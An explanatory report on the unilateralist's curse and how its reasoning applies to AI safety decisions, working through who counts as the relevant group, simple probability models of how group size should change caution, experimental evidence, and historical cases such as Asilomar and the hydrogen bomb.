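# Who counts as the group in unilateralist's-curse reasoning about AI safety actions

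## The unilateralist's curse and the four groups it refers to

The unilateralist's curse arises when several well-meaning people can each take the same step without the others' help or permission. If each acts on their own opinion of the step, one favourable opinion is enough for it to happen, and the person who holds that opinion is often the one who has most overestimated the benefits or underestimated the risks. Harmful steps therefore happen more often than they would if the group followed its members' typical judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described and named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

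Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thought that existing institutions, such as drug testing and treaty negotiations, already keep the problem manageable in much of ordinary life. The exceptions were new technologies, fields with little regulation, and risks that are unlikely but extremely bad. Armstrong gave future artificial intelligence as an example of all three. The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people who discuss AI risk now sometimes cite the curse when they want to stop someone else from doing something. Whether citing it is fair depends a good deal on which group the speaker has in mind.

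### The airborne virus

The first example in the 2016 paper is a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne variant of HIV while working on a vaccine. They have to decide whether to publish. Publication might give somebody a devastating biological weapon, but it could also help people trying to develop defences against one. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

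All the scientists considered the same question and nearly all reached the same conclusion, but the outcome was the one a single scientist preferred. None of them was selfish, and the one who talked need not have been more careless than the others. The outcome would have been the same whichever scientist had been the optimist, and a larger laboratory would have been more likely to include one.

The essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organisations that want to prevent the mistreatment of AI systems that might have morally important mental states. Each organisation judges hard cases correctly nine times out of ten. They all consider whether to make the subject an issue in national politics now, when it would be better to wait. Nine of them see this, and the tenth goes ahead. The chance that all ten judge correctly is only about 35%, so even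 organisations this reliable would get the worse outcome roughly two times in three.

### What the argument assumes

Bostrom and colleagues use the term "unilateralist situation" for one in which each member of a group can take or block a step regardless of what the others want. When any member can block a step, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group will do too little instead of too much. This happens, for example, when a committee cannot meet unless every member attends.

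Within that setting, the argument assumes, among other things, that everyone aims at the common good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper with fuller notes, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) hold that the common good includes the wellbeing of all persons and other morally significant individuals, but otherwise leave its content open. The assumption sets selfishness aside. A company that releases a dangerous product for profit may do great harm, but that is a different problem with different remedies.

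Each person's estimate also contains an error, and these errors are independent and unbiased. If people were optimistic on the whole, even one person acting alone would go ahead too readily, which the 2013 notes treat as a separate problem from the curse. Independence matters because ten people who all relied on the same misleading report will tend to be wrong together, so for this argument they are closer to one person than to ten.

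Finally, the simple model assumes that the value of the step does not depend on who takes it, which is probably false in many practical cases. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that the actors most prone to misjudge an initiative may also carry it out badly, which would make the damage worse than the model implies.

The curse also requires each person to act on their own judgement without considering what the others' restraint might mean. Another LessWrong post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, stresses that agents who do consider this can avoid the curse without communicating. Most people seem not to reason this way. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including some AI researchers, elected policymakers and doctors. Participants usually acted too often, although a reluctance to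 bear sole responsibility for a bad outcome made some of them less likely to act.

### The winner's curse

Economists have studied a similar problem in auctions. Suppose a teacher auctions a jar of coins to a class, and the highest bidder gets the value of the coins. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, report that the average bid is well below what the jar is worth, but the winner almost always pays too much. Engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield noticed the same pattern in auctions of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. When the company won a site, it usually found less oil than it had hoped. This could happen even if its geologists were good at their job, because the sites it won were not a random sample of those it bid on. It won only where it outbid everyone else, which meant the sites its geologists had been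 particularly hopeful about.

According to Bostrom and colleagues, the two curses have the same basic structure. In both, the highest estimate determines the outcome. As more people make estimates, their average tends to get closer to the truth, while the highest one tends to get further above it. But a bidder hopes to gain personally, while a unilateralist hopes to do good. A bidder who overpays also bears most of the loss, whereas the scientist who talks at the conference puts everybody at risk.

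The comparison holds only for auctions of goods with a common value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) distinguishes these goods, such as a raw diamond that any dealer would cut and resell, from goods with a private value, such as a charity dinner with a celebrity. Lower bids from other dealers are a sign that the winner has overestimated the diamond, but lower bids for the dinner are no evidence about how much the winner will enjoy it. The unilateralist's curse treats the worth of a step like the value of the diamond, as a question with a right answer that people can get wrong. When people disagree about a step because they want different things, the others' opposition is therefore much weaker evidence of a mistake, though there might be other reasons to respect it.

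Bidders who understand all this bid less than their own best estimate, and are more cautious still when the value is very uncertain.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a similar remedy for unilateralists, which they call the principle of conformity. It says that someone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should be less willing to act or block alone. The reduction should be large enough that the curse could be expected to disappear if everyone in such situations did the same. They describe three ways to comply and do not claim that any one is always best.

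The first is to deliberate together. The vaccine scientists could share their data and reasoning and hope to agree. This is often the obvious choice, but it takes time, people may not know who else is in the same position, and well-informed people can still disagree after a long discussion. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step.

A person can also correct their own estimate in private. A scientist who favours publication, for example, makes a decisive choice only if every colleague has kept silent, because if one of them has already talked, the secret is out anyway. So the scientist should estimate how good publication is likely to be, given that all the others considered it and decided against it. This estimate will usually be lower than the scientist's first one. How much lower depends on the number of colleagues, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can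 often carry out the full calculation.

The remaining way is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion, or "comply in action, defy in thought", as the paper puts it. Deferring might mean following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote among those able to take the step, or imagining the result of such a vote if there is no way to hold one. Bostrom and colleagues even consider a rule by which the tallest person able to act decides for everyone. They do not expect people to adopt it, and it gives no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement, but it would lift the curse because height is unrelated to optimism. The example is useful because one person still decides alone under this rule, but is no longer selected for being the most optimistic.

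### Four groups

Each of these remedies requires a group to talk with, learn from, poll or obey. In the vaccine story, the same few scientists seem to fill all four roles, so it hardly matters which one is meant. In an auction, the auctioneer knows who has bid, although Armstrong suggests that the participants may include everyone in the world with any interest in the item. Decisions about AI rarely come with a list of participants. In the digital minds example, the essay stipulates ten organisations, but a newspaper or a senator could presumably also turn the moral status of AI systems into a national issue.

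Popular statements of the curse do not settle who belongs to the group. *Unilateralist's curse*, a short reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that "members of a group" deliberate or defer to one another, but does not specify the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes the worry as being about actions taken without the consent of "society at large". That group is far larger than a team of vaccine scientists, and most of its members could not take the action in question.

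The group plays at least four roles in the argument, and it helps to name each one. The division is this report's own and organizes distinctions that Bostrom and colleagues make in passing or leave partly implicit.

- The able group is everyone who could take the step alone. Its size affects how likely it is that somebody will.
- The evidence group is everyone whose judgement of the step should move one's own belief about it.
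- The voting group is everyone whose approval, real or imagined, is to decide whether the step goes ahead.
- The bound group is everyone who has agreed, or has an obligation, to follow the group's decision.

The paper's voting rules draw the voting group from the able group, the people who could act. The logic of the curse doesn't require this, and the arrangement is already somewhat awkward in the vaccine case. As Bostrom and colleagues point out in a note to the 2013 version, only a few experts would be able to publish the dangerous knowledge. Everyone else lacks the facts needed to judge whether publication would be wise, and nobody can supply those facts without releasing the knowledge itself. A public vote would therefore have to be either uninformed or hypothetical.

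The four groups had different members in a historical case that the 2016 paper also uses. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared that they would turn harmless microbes into dangerous ones. The able group was every laboratory that had mastered the technique, and the evidence group was wider. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the biochemist Paul Berg put off some of his experiments after his colleague Robert Pollack raised worries. Berg also knew that many of the biochemists entering the field lacked the safety habits of microbiologists, which is a reason to give weight to microbiologists' views, whether or not they planned to splice genes themselves.

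The voting group was different again. Eleven scientists signed a public letter in July 1974 asking for a pause in certain experiments. In February 1975, a conference of about 150 scientists at Asilomar, California, concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should continue under strict guidelines. Lawyers took part to help with legal and ethical questions, and sixteen journalists came to report.

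The bound group included every laboratory during the voluntary pause, which all of them observed even though many scientists had protested against it. The guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976 bound laboratories less evenly. The NIH funded the vast majority of projects and could withhold their money, but Congress and the states passed none of the laws that legislators had proposed. An American laboratory with private money could therefore have been in the able group without being bound to the same degree as laboratories with NIH funding. The general public, who could have caught any disease that escaped, had no vote at any stage. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists were often criticised for taking the lead on matters of public concern.

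Bostrom and colleagues recognise that the choice of group can change the verdict. In 2013, discussing a whistleblower whose colleagues would probably have voted against him, they wrote that "it makes a difference how the group" of voters or peers is defined. In the 2016 version, they wrote a little more cautiously that a broader definition may avoid some of the principle's unwelcome implications. In both versions, they mention arguments for enlarging the voting group and for shrinking it, and leave the question for further discussion.

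This gap has practical consequences for AI safety. A researcher who belongs to none of the main safety organisations might want to publish a finding that people inside them would rather keep quiet. If those organisations are the voting group, the researcher is outside the group that supposedly has the right to decide. Publishing would not necessarily be defection, which means acting against a decision one has agreed or is obliged to follow, because the researcher may have made no such agreement and have no such obligation. But the researcher still can't ignore the insiders, because they may belong to the evidence group. If they have had the same finding for a year and said nothing, that could be a sign that publication is a mistake.

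## How the size of the group changes how cautious to be

How much the insiders' silence should worry the researcher depends on how many of them could have published the finding and how readily each would have done so. Simple mathematical models can estimate both effects fairly exactly. The models are crude and make poor guides to any single decision, but they show whether a change in the group calls for more or less caution, and roughly how much.

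### The chance that somebody acts

Bostrom and colleagues start with a step whose true value, V*, is positive if the step would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Each of the N agents in the able group sees only an estimate, which is V* plus a random error d that is independent of the other agents' errors. A naive agent acts whenever their estimate is above zero.

Suppose the step is harmful, so that V* is negative. An agent will mistake it for a good step only if the error is big enough to outweigh the harm, which means that d has to be greater than −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no greater than x. One agent then correctly holds back with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N agents hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, or F(−V*)^N. In every other case at least one of them acts. The chance that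 somebody takes the harmful step is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V* is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With five agents, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − 0.841^5, or about 58%. It is 82% with ten agents and over 99.9% with fifty. Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance passes 50% with four agents. Their formula gives 49.9% for four, so passing 50% takes five, but this doesn't affect their argument.

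More harmful steps need a larger group before somebody is likely to take them:

| Agents able to act | True value −1 | True value −2 | True value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 68% | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 74% |

P approaches 1 as N grows, however harmful the step. But better judgement can offset much of the effect of a larger group. Halving everyone's errors has the same effect as doubling the harm, so in a group of ten careful agents, at least one would take a step worth −1 in 21% of cases, not much more often than a single agent whose errors are twice as large. The right-hand column is the least reliable, because people may make very large errors more often than a bell curve implies.

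Changing who counts as able to act can therefore greatly change the estimated chance that someone will. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty technologically advanced nations, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Armstrong adds that most cities could probably afford to do it too. If the scheme's true value were −3, the chance that at least one actor would go ahead would be about 3% with twenty nations and about 74% with a thousand cities, even if the scheme and everyone's judgement stayed the same. But Armstrong does not expect a single city to start such a project over the objections of the rest of the world, which suggests that being able to pay for a step is not enough to count as able to take it.

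Naive groups hardly ever miss a good step. If V* is +1, the group fails to act only if all five agents are too pessimistic, which happens about 1 time in 10,000. The pattern reverses when any one agent can block the step. A good step worth +1 that needs the consent of all five will fail 58% of the time, while a harmful one worth −1 will almost never get through.

Adding well-meaning and equally competent people makes a group's decisions worse when any member can act alone, because the most optimistic member's estimate then determines whether the group acts. That member's error is on average 1.2 standard deviations above zero in a group of five and 2.2 above in a group of fifty. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, is the usual reason for expecting larger groups to do better. If people are right more often than not and make independent mistakes, a larger group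 is more likely to be right. But the theorem concerns the group's typical judgement, not its most optimistic one. If five agents averaged their estimates, they would wrongly favour a step worth −1 only about 1% of the time.

### Reasoning as if one's choice were decisive

In the private correction that Bostrom and colleagues describe, each agent judges the step as if everyone else had decided against it, because the agent's choice is decisive only in that case. The agent does not need to observe the others holding back.

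An agent learns nothing about whether a step is good just from having the highest estimate, because somebody has the highest estimate either way. The formula for this correction in the 2013 version of the paper conditions only on that fact, so it leaves the agent's initial beliefs unchanged. An agent does learn something by combining their own estimate with the fact that no one else's was high enough for them to act. The paper's method for finding the best threshold uses both.

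Suppose all the agents will act only on estimates above some threshold T. In the paper's example, the true values of steps also follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Good and bad steps are then equally common, and the error in an estimate is typically as large as the real value of the step. The best threshold is the T that maximises

∫ V p(V) [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

Here p(V) describes how common steps of value V are, and the part in square brackets is the earlier formula with T in place of zero. The integral adds up the values of all possible steps, each weighted by how common it is and how likely somebody is to take it.

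For an agent alone, the best threshold is 0. For two agents it is 0.54, and for four it is 1.

An agent whose estimate is 0.54 should expect the step to be worth only half that, or 0.27, because half of the variation in estimates comes from error. That is still positive, so an agent alone should act. If there is a second agent, though, the first agent's choice matters only when the second agent's estimate was below 0.54. That lower estimate is evidence against the step, and it reduces the expected value from 0.27 to almost exactly zero. With three other agents, it takes an estimate of 1 to offset the evidence against the step.

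These thresholds prevent most of the harm in the earlier example. At least one of four naive agents takes a step worth −1 about half the time, but with a threshold of 1 this happens only 9% of the time. The threshold also lowers the chance that someone takes a step worth +1, from almost 100% to about 94%. Averaged over all possible steps, four naive agents achieve a value of 0.23, less than the 0.28 that any one of them would achieve alone. With the threshold they achieve 0.33, and they would achieve 0.40 with perfect knowledge.

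*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) shows that the best strategy for all members of a group to follow is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member can improve the outcome by changing only their own behaviour. The result covers agents who share the same aims, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. Roughly, if a change by one agent would help, then a small change in the same direction by all of them would help too, and the original strategy would not have been the best.

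### When everyone reasons this way

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the formula for naive agents but objects that, in informal discussion, people often assume the curse affects any large group of altruists, naive or not.

The post analyzes what fully rational agents would do in a simpler setting. Suppose fifteen researchers could each publish the same risky paper. The paper is equally likely to be good or harmful for the world, and each researcher has a private impression that is correct 75% of the time. Publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a good one.

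It would not be rational for all fifteen researchers to publish whenever their impression was favourable. If they did, a researcher whose choice decided whether the paper came out could infer that the other fourteen had unfavourable impressions. The researcher's own favourable impression cancels out one of these, which leaves thirteen. Each of the thirteen divides the odds that the paper is good rather than harmful by three, so the odds against it are 3^13 to 1, or about 1.6 million to 1, and the researcher should not publish.

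But every other researcher can reason the same way. If they all conclude that they should stay silent whatever they think, their silence is no longer evidence. A researcher with a favourable impression is then back to a 75% chance that the paper is good and should publish, so the reasoning is circular.

The way out is for each researcher to publish on a favourable impression only some of the time. Call this probability a. Anyone with an unfavourable impression stays silent. A given colleague will then publish a good paper with probability 0.75a and a harmful one with probability 0.25a. For a researcher with a favourable impression whose choice is decisive, the odds that the paper is good are

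3 × [(1 − 0.75a) / (1 − 0.25a)]^14

The 3 comes from the researcher's own impression, and the remaining factor comes from the silence of fourteen colleagues. The researcher should always publish on a favourable impression if these odds are better than even, and never if they are worse. Publishing and staying silent are both rational only when the odds are exactly even. Setting the expression equal to 1 gives a = 0.145, so each researcher should publish about 14.5% of the time after a favourable impression.

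In practice, nobody would have to decide at random whether to act. Evidence varies in strength, so people can set a threshold and act only on the strongest cases.

The same calculation for other group sizes gives the following results, with a majority vote for comparison:

| Able group | Somebody takes a harmful step: naive agents | How often each rational agent acts on a favourable impression | Somebody takes a harmful step: rational agents | Nobody takes a good step: rational agents | Majority vote is wrong |
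|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 70% | 44% | 11% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 43% | 43% | 14% | 10% |
| 15 | 99% | 14.5% | 43% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 51 | over 99.9% | 4% | 42% | 19% | under 0.1% |

As the group grows, the chance that rational agents take a harmful step settles at about 42%. From three members upwards, enlarging the group means that each member should be much more cautious, but it hardly changes how often the group does harm. Each member's readiness to act is roughly 2.2 divided by the number of members, so doubling the group halves it. The expected number of members who act on a harmful step therefore stays about the same, as does the chance that at least one does.

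Even when its members are rational, a group of fifteen gets about 30% of its decisions wrong, counting both kinds of error, whereas one researcher deciding alone would get 25% wrong. The group would do better if one member decided for everyone, even if that member were chosen by an arbitrary rule such as picking the tallest. This is consistent with Armstrong's theorem, which covers only strategies that everyone shares. Armstrong thought it plausible that agents could do better by taking on different roles. Voting is better still, but it works only if the researchers know about one another and communicate.

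The mathematics comes from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. Any juror can then secure an acquittal alone, just as any researcher can publish alone. Acquitting a guilty defendant corresponds to publishing a harmful paper, and convicting an innocent one to withholding a good paper. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that a unanimity rule can make both errors common, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. This is the same effect as the rising share of good steps that nobody takes. In their model, both errors disappear as the jury grows under any rule that requires a fixed share of the votes short of unanimity.

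The 42% limit depends heavily on the numbers chosen. With impressions that are right 90% of the time, a large rational group takes a harmful step 24% of the time, and with impressions that are right 60% of the time it does so 56% of the time. The limit also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a harmful publication is a little more than twice as bad as a missed good one, researchers should be 70% sure before publishing. With the original 75% accuracy, a large group then publishes a harmful paper only 12% of the time, but it withholds a good one 69% of the time. Many people in AI safety presumably think that the worst mistakes are far more than twice as bad as missed opportunities, and under this model they should be even more cautious. If the harm is bad enough compared with the missed benefit, nobody should act on a single impression that is only 75% accurate.

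It also matters that no researcher in this example can be more than 75% sure on their own evidence. In the bell-curve model, somebody will occasionally have extremely strong evidence, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person, so rational groups do better as they grow. With the best thresholds, the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 falls from 16% with one agent to 12% with two and 9% with four. Extra members therefore help a rational group when a few people might have nearly conclusive evidence, but make little difference when everyone's evidence is weak. In both cases, each member has to become more cautious as the group grows.

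### How much other people's silence means

The equilibrium also affects how much an outsider should infer from the insiders' silence. Silence from fourteen naive colleagues is overwhelming evidence against publishing. But fourteen rational colleagues would each have been unlikely to publish even with a favourable impression, so their combined silence counts as exactly as much evidence as one unfavourable impression. This follows from the condition that the odds must be even, and it holds for any number of colleagues, as long as all of them are in equilibrium.

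An outside researcher who hears that a dozen laboratories have kept quiet about a finding needs to know why. Their silence is a strong warning if they usually publish what they find, but a weak one if they rarely publish such findings, whether from caution about the curse or for any other reason. People who discuss the curse and resolve to be more careful make their silence less informative to everyone else.

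Another result in Armstrong's paper is relevant to outsiders. When the best shared strategy involves acting only some of the time, a single agent can act more or less often without changing the expected outcome. Suppose fourteen of the fifteen researchers follow the equilibrium, and the last one publishes whenever their impression is favourable. The chance of publishing a harmful paper rises from 43% to 55%, but the chance of withholding a good one falls from 18% to 5%. Since good and harmful papers are equally common and the two mistakes are equally bad, the changes cancel out.

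This gives a researcher less freedom to act than it might appear to. If a second researcher does the same, the share of wrong decisions rises from 30% to 33%, and if all fifteen do, it rises to 49%, about as bad as tossing a coin. A researcher also usually can't know whether the others are showing the right amount of restraint. One more eager person makes things worse if the others are already too eager, but better if they are too timid.

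### Miscounting the group

All of these rules require an agent to know N, at least roughly. Suppose fifteen people could publish, but each thinks only of a small circle and believes the number is five. Each will act on 43% of favourable impressions instead of 14.5%. Somebody will publish a harmful paper 82% of the time, even though each person reasoned correctly from the number they assumed.

Overestimating the size of the group also does harm. Five people who believe there are fifteen of them will publish a harmful paper only 17% of the time, compared with 43% if they had counted correctly, but they will withhold a good paper 56% of the time, compared with 14%. Somebody who invokes a group of thousands when only a handful of people could take the step is asking for too much restraint.

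Overestimating the size of the group is probably safer than underestimating it when a wrong action would be far worse than a missed opportunity. But overestimating could do more damage when delay is dangerous, for example when a known flaw in a widely used system stays unfixed while everyone waits.

A person does not need a precise figure for the group's size, however. Being unsure whether the able group has one member or ten is a serious problem, because going from one agent to four moves the best threshold in the bell-curve model from 0 to 1. The threshold changes little between forty agents and fifty, so uncertainty in that range matters very little.

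### How people behave in experiments

The models disagree about harm in large groups mainly because they assume different behaviour, so which model applies depends on how real people act. The evidence from related problems is mixed but fairly encouraging. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites experiments in which individual jurors did take account of when their votes would be decisive, although the theory predicted the verdicts of whole juries less well. It also cites a study of federal auctions in which firms were very good at avoiding the winner's curse. However, firms that bid repeatedly can see the results of their mistakes, while someone deciding whether to release a dangerous finding may never get that feedback.

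Lewis and colleagues tested how people make unilateral decisions. Their eight main experiments included AI researchers, elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers and judges, who responded to scenarios, and laypeople, who played economic games. Another 847 people took part in three supplementary studies. In every case, the people who could impose an outcome on the rest shared the same goal but had different information about whether the outcome would serve it. This rules out selfishness and conflicting values as explanations, so if participants act too often, the cause must lie in how they handle their information.

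People often imposed an outcome when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. In this they behaved much like a naive agent. Their aversion to bearing sole responsibility made them more cautious, but usually not enough to offset this tendency.

*Unilateralist*, a 2025 computer simulation by Baldava, reconstructs the rules of one of the games. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses B, in which case everyone has to accept B. Each member privately receives a hint that points to one box and comes with a reliability between 51% and 100%. Before seeing the hint, each member chooses the lowest reliability at which they would impose B.

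The best threshold is easy to work out for this game. If everyone uses the threshold t, written as a fraction, a member whose hint favours B with reliability t should be indifferent between the boxes when everyone else has held back. With reliabilities spread evenly between one half and 1, this gives

t / (1 − t) = [(2 − t) / t]^(N − 1)

The solution is about 74% for a group of three, 89% for ten and 97% for fifty. The size of the prize doesn't matter, because the members want the right box whatever it contains.

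Baldava's settings for human players, which approximate the experimental data, give a very different pattern. With a prize of one cent, the average threshold in a group of three is about 76%, close to the best one. But it rises by only 0.025 percentage points for each additional member, reaching just 77% in a group of fifty. If all fifty members used that threshold, somebody would impose box B about 93% of the time when the prize was in A, compared with about 6% with the best threshold. These settings come from Baldava's model and are not statistics that Lewis and colleagues report, so the exact figures may be somewhat off, but the gap is so large that moderate errors would hardly matter.

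On these figures, people in a small group are about as cautious as they should be, but they fail to become more cautious as the group grows. This makes the choice of group rather important in practice. Telling an AI researcher that fifty others could take the same step may not change the researcher's behaviour much unless somebody also explains why a larger group calls for more caution.

Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar increases the average threshold by 4.4 percentage points in Baldava's model. This increase makes people in a group of three more cautious than the best strategy requires, but in a group of fifty it closes only about a fifth of the gap between the average threshold and the best one. Lewis and colleagues likewise found that responsibility aversion reduced excessive action when only a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high.

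Unfortunately, fear of blame probably restrains people most in small groups, where the curse is weakest. It might restrain the heads of three leading AI companies, each of whom knows that the choice is largely theirs. It would probably do less to restrain one of several hundred researchers with access to the same finding, who in theory should be far more cautious. According to Baldava, one of the main remedies that Lewis and colleagues suggest is to limit how many people can impose the outcome. This does not rely on anyone adjusting their threshold correctly, but it requires someone to know who is able to act.

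## Counting who is able to act or to block

Anyone who applies the formulas to a real decision has to determine N by working out who could take the step, and that depends first on what the step is.

### What counts as the same step

Until the late 1970s, according to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked it out and printed it, because they believed secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Who was able to act depends on how the action is defined. The four governments could disclose an official design and the magazine could not, but the group able to make the mechanism public by any route also included everyone with the skill and patience to reconstruct it.

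A broader description of the act gives a larger N, but the argument is useless if the description is too narrow or too broad. With enough detail, only one agent can perform the act. Nobody else can publish this particular paper under this particular name, for example, so N is 1 and there is no curse. A very broad description makes the able group enormous, but somebody in it has usually acted already. Thousands of people could "do something that speeds up AI", and many have, so no single person's choice is decisive.

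Two acts can reasonably count as the same step if, once somebody has done one, doing the other would add little further good or harm. This fits the unilateralist's curse, in which an agent's choice matters only if nobody else has acted.

Suppose a researcher finds a way to strip the safeguards from an openly available AI model. If other methods would do the same damage equally well, the group able to act is everyone who could publish any of them. If several are already public, the researcher's version probably adds little, and the unilateralist situation is over. But if the new method is so simple that people without technical skills could use it, publishing it is a different action from publishing the older ones, and fewer people may be able to do it.

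The physicist Joseph Rotblat had to make a judgement of this kind in 1939, when he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, so a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. Only he could reveal his own measurements, but he assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments and could reveal the same thing. He kept quiet at first, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others did too. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues, which led to the British atomic bomb project.

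The description of a step can also include its timing. "Start an AI rights movement" and "start an AI rights movement this year" are different steps if a premature campaign would do lasting damage. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that the earlier an organisation acts alone, the more likely it is that the others would have waited much longer, and that it has moved too soon. An organisation that acts shortly before its peers would have has less reason to worry. It may therefore be wrong to infer from everyone's inaction so far that they oppose ever acting.

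### Ability comes in degrees

Even when the description of an action is settled, people's ability to take it is usually a matter of degree. Many people in mid-nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, but it was easier for a wealthy grazier like Thomas Austin, who imported one or two dozen in 1859. Other actions require rare skills or access that few people have. Releasing an organism with a gene drive, a technique that passes an altered gene to nearly all offspring, requires a laboratory that can make one, although anyone who knows the instructions could publish them.

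A partly able person can count as a fraction of a fully able one when estimating the chance that somebody acts. Suppose five people could certainly carry out a step worth −1, and the chance that at least one of them does is 58%. Adding fifty people who are just as likely to misjudge the step, but would succeed at it only one time in ten, raises the chance to 81%, about the same as adding five fully able people.

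The same fractions do not work for weighing other people's inaction as evidence. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of success may not try because the attempt looks hopeless, whatever they think of the goal. An estimate of the risk should include such people, but their inaction is very weak evidence about whether the step is a good one.

Some steps require a few people acting together. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes a movement that no single advocate could start but any two could. Strictly speaking, the group of those able to act alone is then empty, yet something very like the curse remains. If ten organisations each judge correctly nine times out of ten, the chance that at least two wrongly favour the movement is 26%, compared with 65% for at least one. With fifty organisations, the chance that at least two do so rises to 97%, so needing a partner, which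 is a real safeguard in a small field, offers almost no protection in a large one.

It is harder to count who is legally free to act. An employee with a confidentiality agreement can still publish a secret, and whether to count that person depends on how likely the penalties are to deter someone who sincerely believes that publication would do good. Laws can reduce the number of people able to act within a country, but Bostrom and colleagues note that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws creates a new unilateralist situation between nations. The country with the most favorable view of the activity is the most likely to permit it. If a project can move freely, the relevant N may be closer to the number of possible host countries than to the number of people at home who want to run it.

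Some people are unable to act only because they decided long ago not to acquire the means, which is relevant to who should have a vote.

### When it matters who acts

The assumption that an action has the same value whoever takes it often fails when insiders and outsiders could say the same thing. Suppose someone warns that an AI company tests its models carelessly. People would give the warning more weight if it came from an employee who had seen the tests than if it came from an outsider, when they might treat it as one more opinion. The employee's warning would therefore probably do more good if it is correct and more harm if it is mistaken.

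The employee may also face consequences that the outsider does not. For instance, the company might respond to an employee speaking out by excluding its safety staff from important discussions. An employee who thinks the warning is true and useful could reasonably stay silent for this reason. An outsider would be wrong to read that silence as a judgment that the warning is bad, because the employee decided against a different action, with a different value, from the one open to the outsider.

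Where the action's value differs between groups of actors, counting the groups separately is better than looking for a single N. Suppose five insiders could make a disclosure worth −1, and fifty outsiders could make a clumsier version worth −2. There is a 58% chance that at least one insider discloses and a 68% chance that at least one outsider does, so the worse version is more likely. The chance that someone in either group acts is 87%.

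The people who act may also be a poor selection from those able to act. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives two reasons to expect this. People tend to overrate their own ideas, and those more willing to take risks will act more often. If risk-takers are also worse at carrying out delicate initiatives, averaging the value across everyone who could act gives too optimistic an estimate of what will happen.

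Whether insiders or outsiders do better depends on the case. For example, an outsider with no commercial interest in the outcome may be more believable than a company employee.

### Silence from people who never considered the step

Being able to take a step is different from having considered it. In the earlier example, a risky paper is equally likely to be good or harmful, and a researcher's favourable impression of it is right 75% of the time. For now, the assumption is that anyone else who had considered publishing the same thing and formed a favourable impression would have gone ahead.

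If the researcher knows nothing about anyone else, the chance that publication is good is 75%. If one other person considered it and declined, that person's unfavourable impression cancels the researcher's favourable one, and the chance is 50%. If two people declined it is 25%, and if five did it is about 1%. These figures stay the same whether ten other people or ten thousand never had the idea, because someone who never considered publishing made no judgement about it and so provides no evidence.

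An argument of the form "hundreds of people could have done this, and none of them has" therefore leaves out the most important number, which is how many of them have considered doing it. Their inaction is evidence about whether the step is wise only to the extent that they have already weighed it up. The total number who could act affects how likely somebody is to do so in future, if the idea spreads.

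Economists have studied the same difficulty in investment. *Biased social learning* (Herrera and Hörner, 2013) models people who arrive at random times and decide whether to invest. Later arrivals see only the investments, so they can't tell whether an absence of investment means that people declined or that nobody arrived. People in the model still learn the truth in the long run if individual evidence can be arbitrarily strong. If its strength has a limit, they may instead fall into a cascade, in which everyone ignores their own evidence and copies what earlier people seem to have decided.

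Sometimes refusals are visible. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) mentions patients who turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the transplant queue refused them. These patients know that someone before them said no, though later refusals add little information if they only copy earlier ones. Unpublished findings and campaigns that nobody has launched leave no such record.

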